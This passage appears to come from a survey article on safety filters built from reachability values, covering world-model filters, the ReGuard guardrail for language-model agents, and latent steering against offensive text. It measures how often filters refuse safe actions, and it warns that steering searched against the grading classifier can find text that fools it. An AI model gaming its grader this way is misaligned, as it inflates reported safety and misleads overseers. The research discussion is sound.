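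Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify this kind of caution in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe steps and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the unsafe one. The share of all safe steps that fall in such mixed cells is therefore the smallest share such a filter can refuse while blocking every recorded unsafe step. In a visual navigation task, this share was lowest when a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, supplied the filter's state. That filter also refused the fewest safe actions, though no encoder can recover information that the camera didn't capture.

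Some failures are missing from the recordings altogether. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car with two forbidden areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. When a planned path led into that area, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the learned value was far too optimistic. Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, d. It then replaces the constraint function with

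max{ ĝ, κ(d − d₀) }

where κ is a positive scale and d₀ a threshold. The agent now treats unfamiliar situations as forbidden, which directly counters its tendency to drift towards errors in ĝ. Seo and colleagues choose d₀ so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. That limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that every unfamiliar failure exceeds the threshold, since the networks may agree on the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead measures the model's errors while the robot is running and uses the worst safety value within a range that grows with them.

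### Agents that act through text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the safety value to agents built on large language models. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model fine-tuned to estimate S for each possible output and to replace outputs that it rates as unsafe. The state is a text description of the situation, encoded by the model.

ReGuard learns to predict future violations from text, but it does not learn the constraint function. During training, a simulator supplies the exact distance to the nearest obstacle or, in a shopping task, the total in the cart minus the budget. ReGuard again uses Fisac's recursion, extended in the driving tasks to require that the car also reach a goal area.

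In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed between two obstacles and can steer left, steer right or go straight. The table reports runs in which each model chose every action itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
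| Language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training on the task, and current models would probably do better. ReGuard's main weakness was that it often rated unsafe actions as safe. It correctly identified only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

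Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models, which raised the success rate of each. A classifier trained to recognise only actions that cause an immediate crash helped little, even when they paired it with a good recovery policy, because it reacted too late, as the one-step check did with the braking car.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from 7 of 8 starting carts, while ReGuard's base model succeeded from 5. With so few carts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

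The text in these tests contained what the agent needed to predict failure, such as the car's position and heading, or the prices and the number of actions left. With a real website or user, much more of this information may be hidden. ReGuard also doesn't solve the full problem, because it accounts for reaching a goal but not for reaching it at the lowest cost. In the shopping task, for example, nothing in the value function discourages the agent from removing the item the user wanted most.

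The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead builds a filter from a scripted agent's logs and tests it with that agent and three language models.

Another substitute is to let a language model forecast the consequences of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts, which do not use a reachability value, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Blocking actions with bad forecasts improved rule-following for all four agents on digital office tasks, but used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four. The forecasts were also much less reliable several steps ahead, where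 a safety value would be most useful.

### When the same classifier trains and grades

For harmful text, g does have to be learned. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, take it from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. Their state is the language model's internal representation, at its twentieth layer, of the latest token (a word or part of a word). They note that the exact state would be the model's whole stored context, which grows with every token. The reduced state may therefore leave out information that affects later text.

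The learned value also differs from S because it contains no minimum over actions. It predicts the worst future score if the language model continues undisturbed, always choosing its most likely token. When the predicted score is bad, the method tries small random changes to the internal representation and keeps the one with the best predicted value.

On Llama 2, the version trained with Fisac's recursion correctly classified 98 per cent of the offensive completions and 75 per cent of the inoffensive ones. Of the two earlier methods compared, SAP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control almost nothing. But offensive completions are uncommon. They made up 14 per cent of Llama 2's output on one test set, where about three in five warnings would be false at these rates.

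For prompts that had led to offensive text, steering made 85 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's completions inoffensive, compared with 12 per cent for SAP and 33 per cent for RE-Control. With Falcon-7B, the figures were 54 per cent for steering, 30 per cent for SAP and 17 per cent for RE-Control. The steered text was usually less closely related to the prompt.

The classifier used to train the value function also scored these results. The method searches for changes that lower the classifier's predicted score, so it can find text that the classifier wrongly scores as safe, which would still raise the reported safety rate. Politely worded dangerous instructions might also pass, because the classifier detects only offensive language. Human readers or an independently trained classifier could measure how much of the improvement is real.
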